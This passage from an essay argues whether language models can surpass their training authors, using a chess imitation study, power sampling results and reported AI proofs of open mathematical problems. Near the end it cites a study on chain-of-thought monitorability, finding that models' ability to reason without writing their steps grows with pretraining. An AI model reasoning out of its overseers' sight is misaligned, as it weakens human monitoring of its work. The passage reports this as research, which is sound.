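At a temperature of 1, the model's performance is an average of the players' performances, so it plays no better than the best player. But as the temperature approaches zero, the model always plays the most common move, which is in effect a vote among the players. Suppose players find the best move in a position half the time and otherwise make one of five different mistakes, each 10 per cent of the time. The low-temperature model always finds the best move.

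Voting can't correct mistakes that most players share. If 60 per cent of them make the same mistake in a position, the low-temperature model will make it every time. Zhang and colleagues think this is why their third model failed to surpass the 1500-rated players it learned from. Its training games were less varied, so the players' mistakes cancelled out less. Zhang and colleagues also found that most of the benefit of voting came from a few positions where a blunder would have seriously hurt the player's chances.

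Imitating the careful writers in the earlier example, who were right 90 per cent of the time, would similarly limit a model's accuracy. If their errors differ from one another, the model can exceed that limit by giving the most common answer. This requires no new skill, and Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that their models only remove errors and show no evidence of novel reasoning.

Later work on language models suggests that this helps less when most of the model's attempts are wrong, because its most likely answer is then usually wrong too. Power sampling, which also favours the base model's likely answers, worked well on MATH500 but hardly helped on the harder AIME problems.

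### Proofs that no author had written

On the strictest version of the ceiling, an assistant can't do what no author in its training text has done. Open problems in mathematics are a clear test, because their proofs are by definition missing from that text. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem.

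The problem concerns operators, which are rules that turn each vector in a space into another vector. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, but at least two, every linear operator maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the whole space and the subspace containing only zero. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. An internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

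A result on matrix multiplication is even harder to explain as the imitation of an expert. Researchers had spent decades lowering the exponent that describes how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, and many expected it to reach 2. An accurate simulation of a leading expert from the training text might well have predicted 2 as well. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026).

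Some of these results involved more human help than others. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the team of AI agents that Google DeepMind used to prove a case of this conjecture in number theory. But one proof that a model found on its own is enough to refute the strict ceiling.

These proofs are still consistent with a weaker limit. Perhaps each step is one that a good mathematician could have taken, and the models succeeded because they had read more, could try far more approaches and didn't tire. A model might, for example, solve a problem in one field with a technique from another when no single person knew both well enough to connect them. The character would then be a recognisable mathematician with superhuman reading and patience. But it would be hard to call such an assistant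 limited to human level when it solves problems that no human who tried could solve.

The proofs also don't show which training stage supplied the ability. Pretraining may have taught the network every technique it needed, and post-training may have made each step more reliable, which matters a lot in a long argument. Or reinforcement learning may have taught it methods the base model lacked, as fine-tuning taught the 1930 model to repair software.

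Some of the ability may lie outside the weights. A proof checker can reward correct proofs during training and also reject failed attempts after training, while the model works on a new problem. A system that makes a million attempts and keeps the one that passes can produce a proof its model would almost never write in a single attempt.

Pretraining seems to matter for at least one part of mathematical ability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing down their steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. To separate the contributions of pretraining and post-training to a particular proof, a developer would have to give the base model the same problem, tools, proof checker and number of attempts as the post-trained model, with a prompt good enough to make it try. If the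 base model succeeded, post-training was not necessary.
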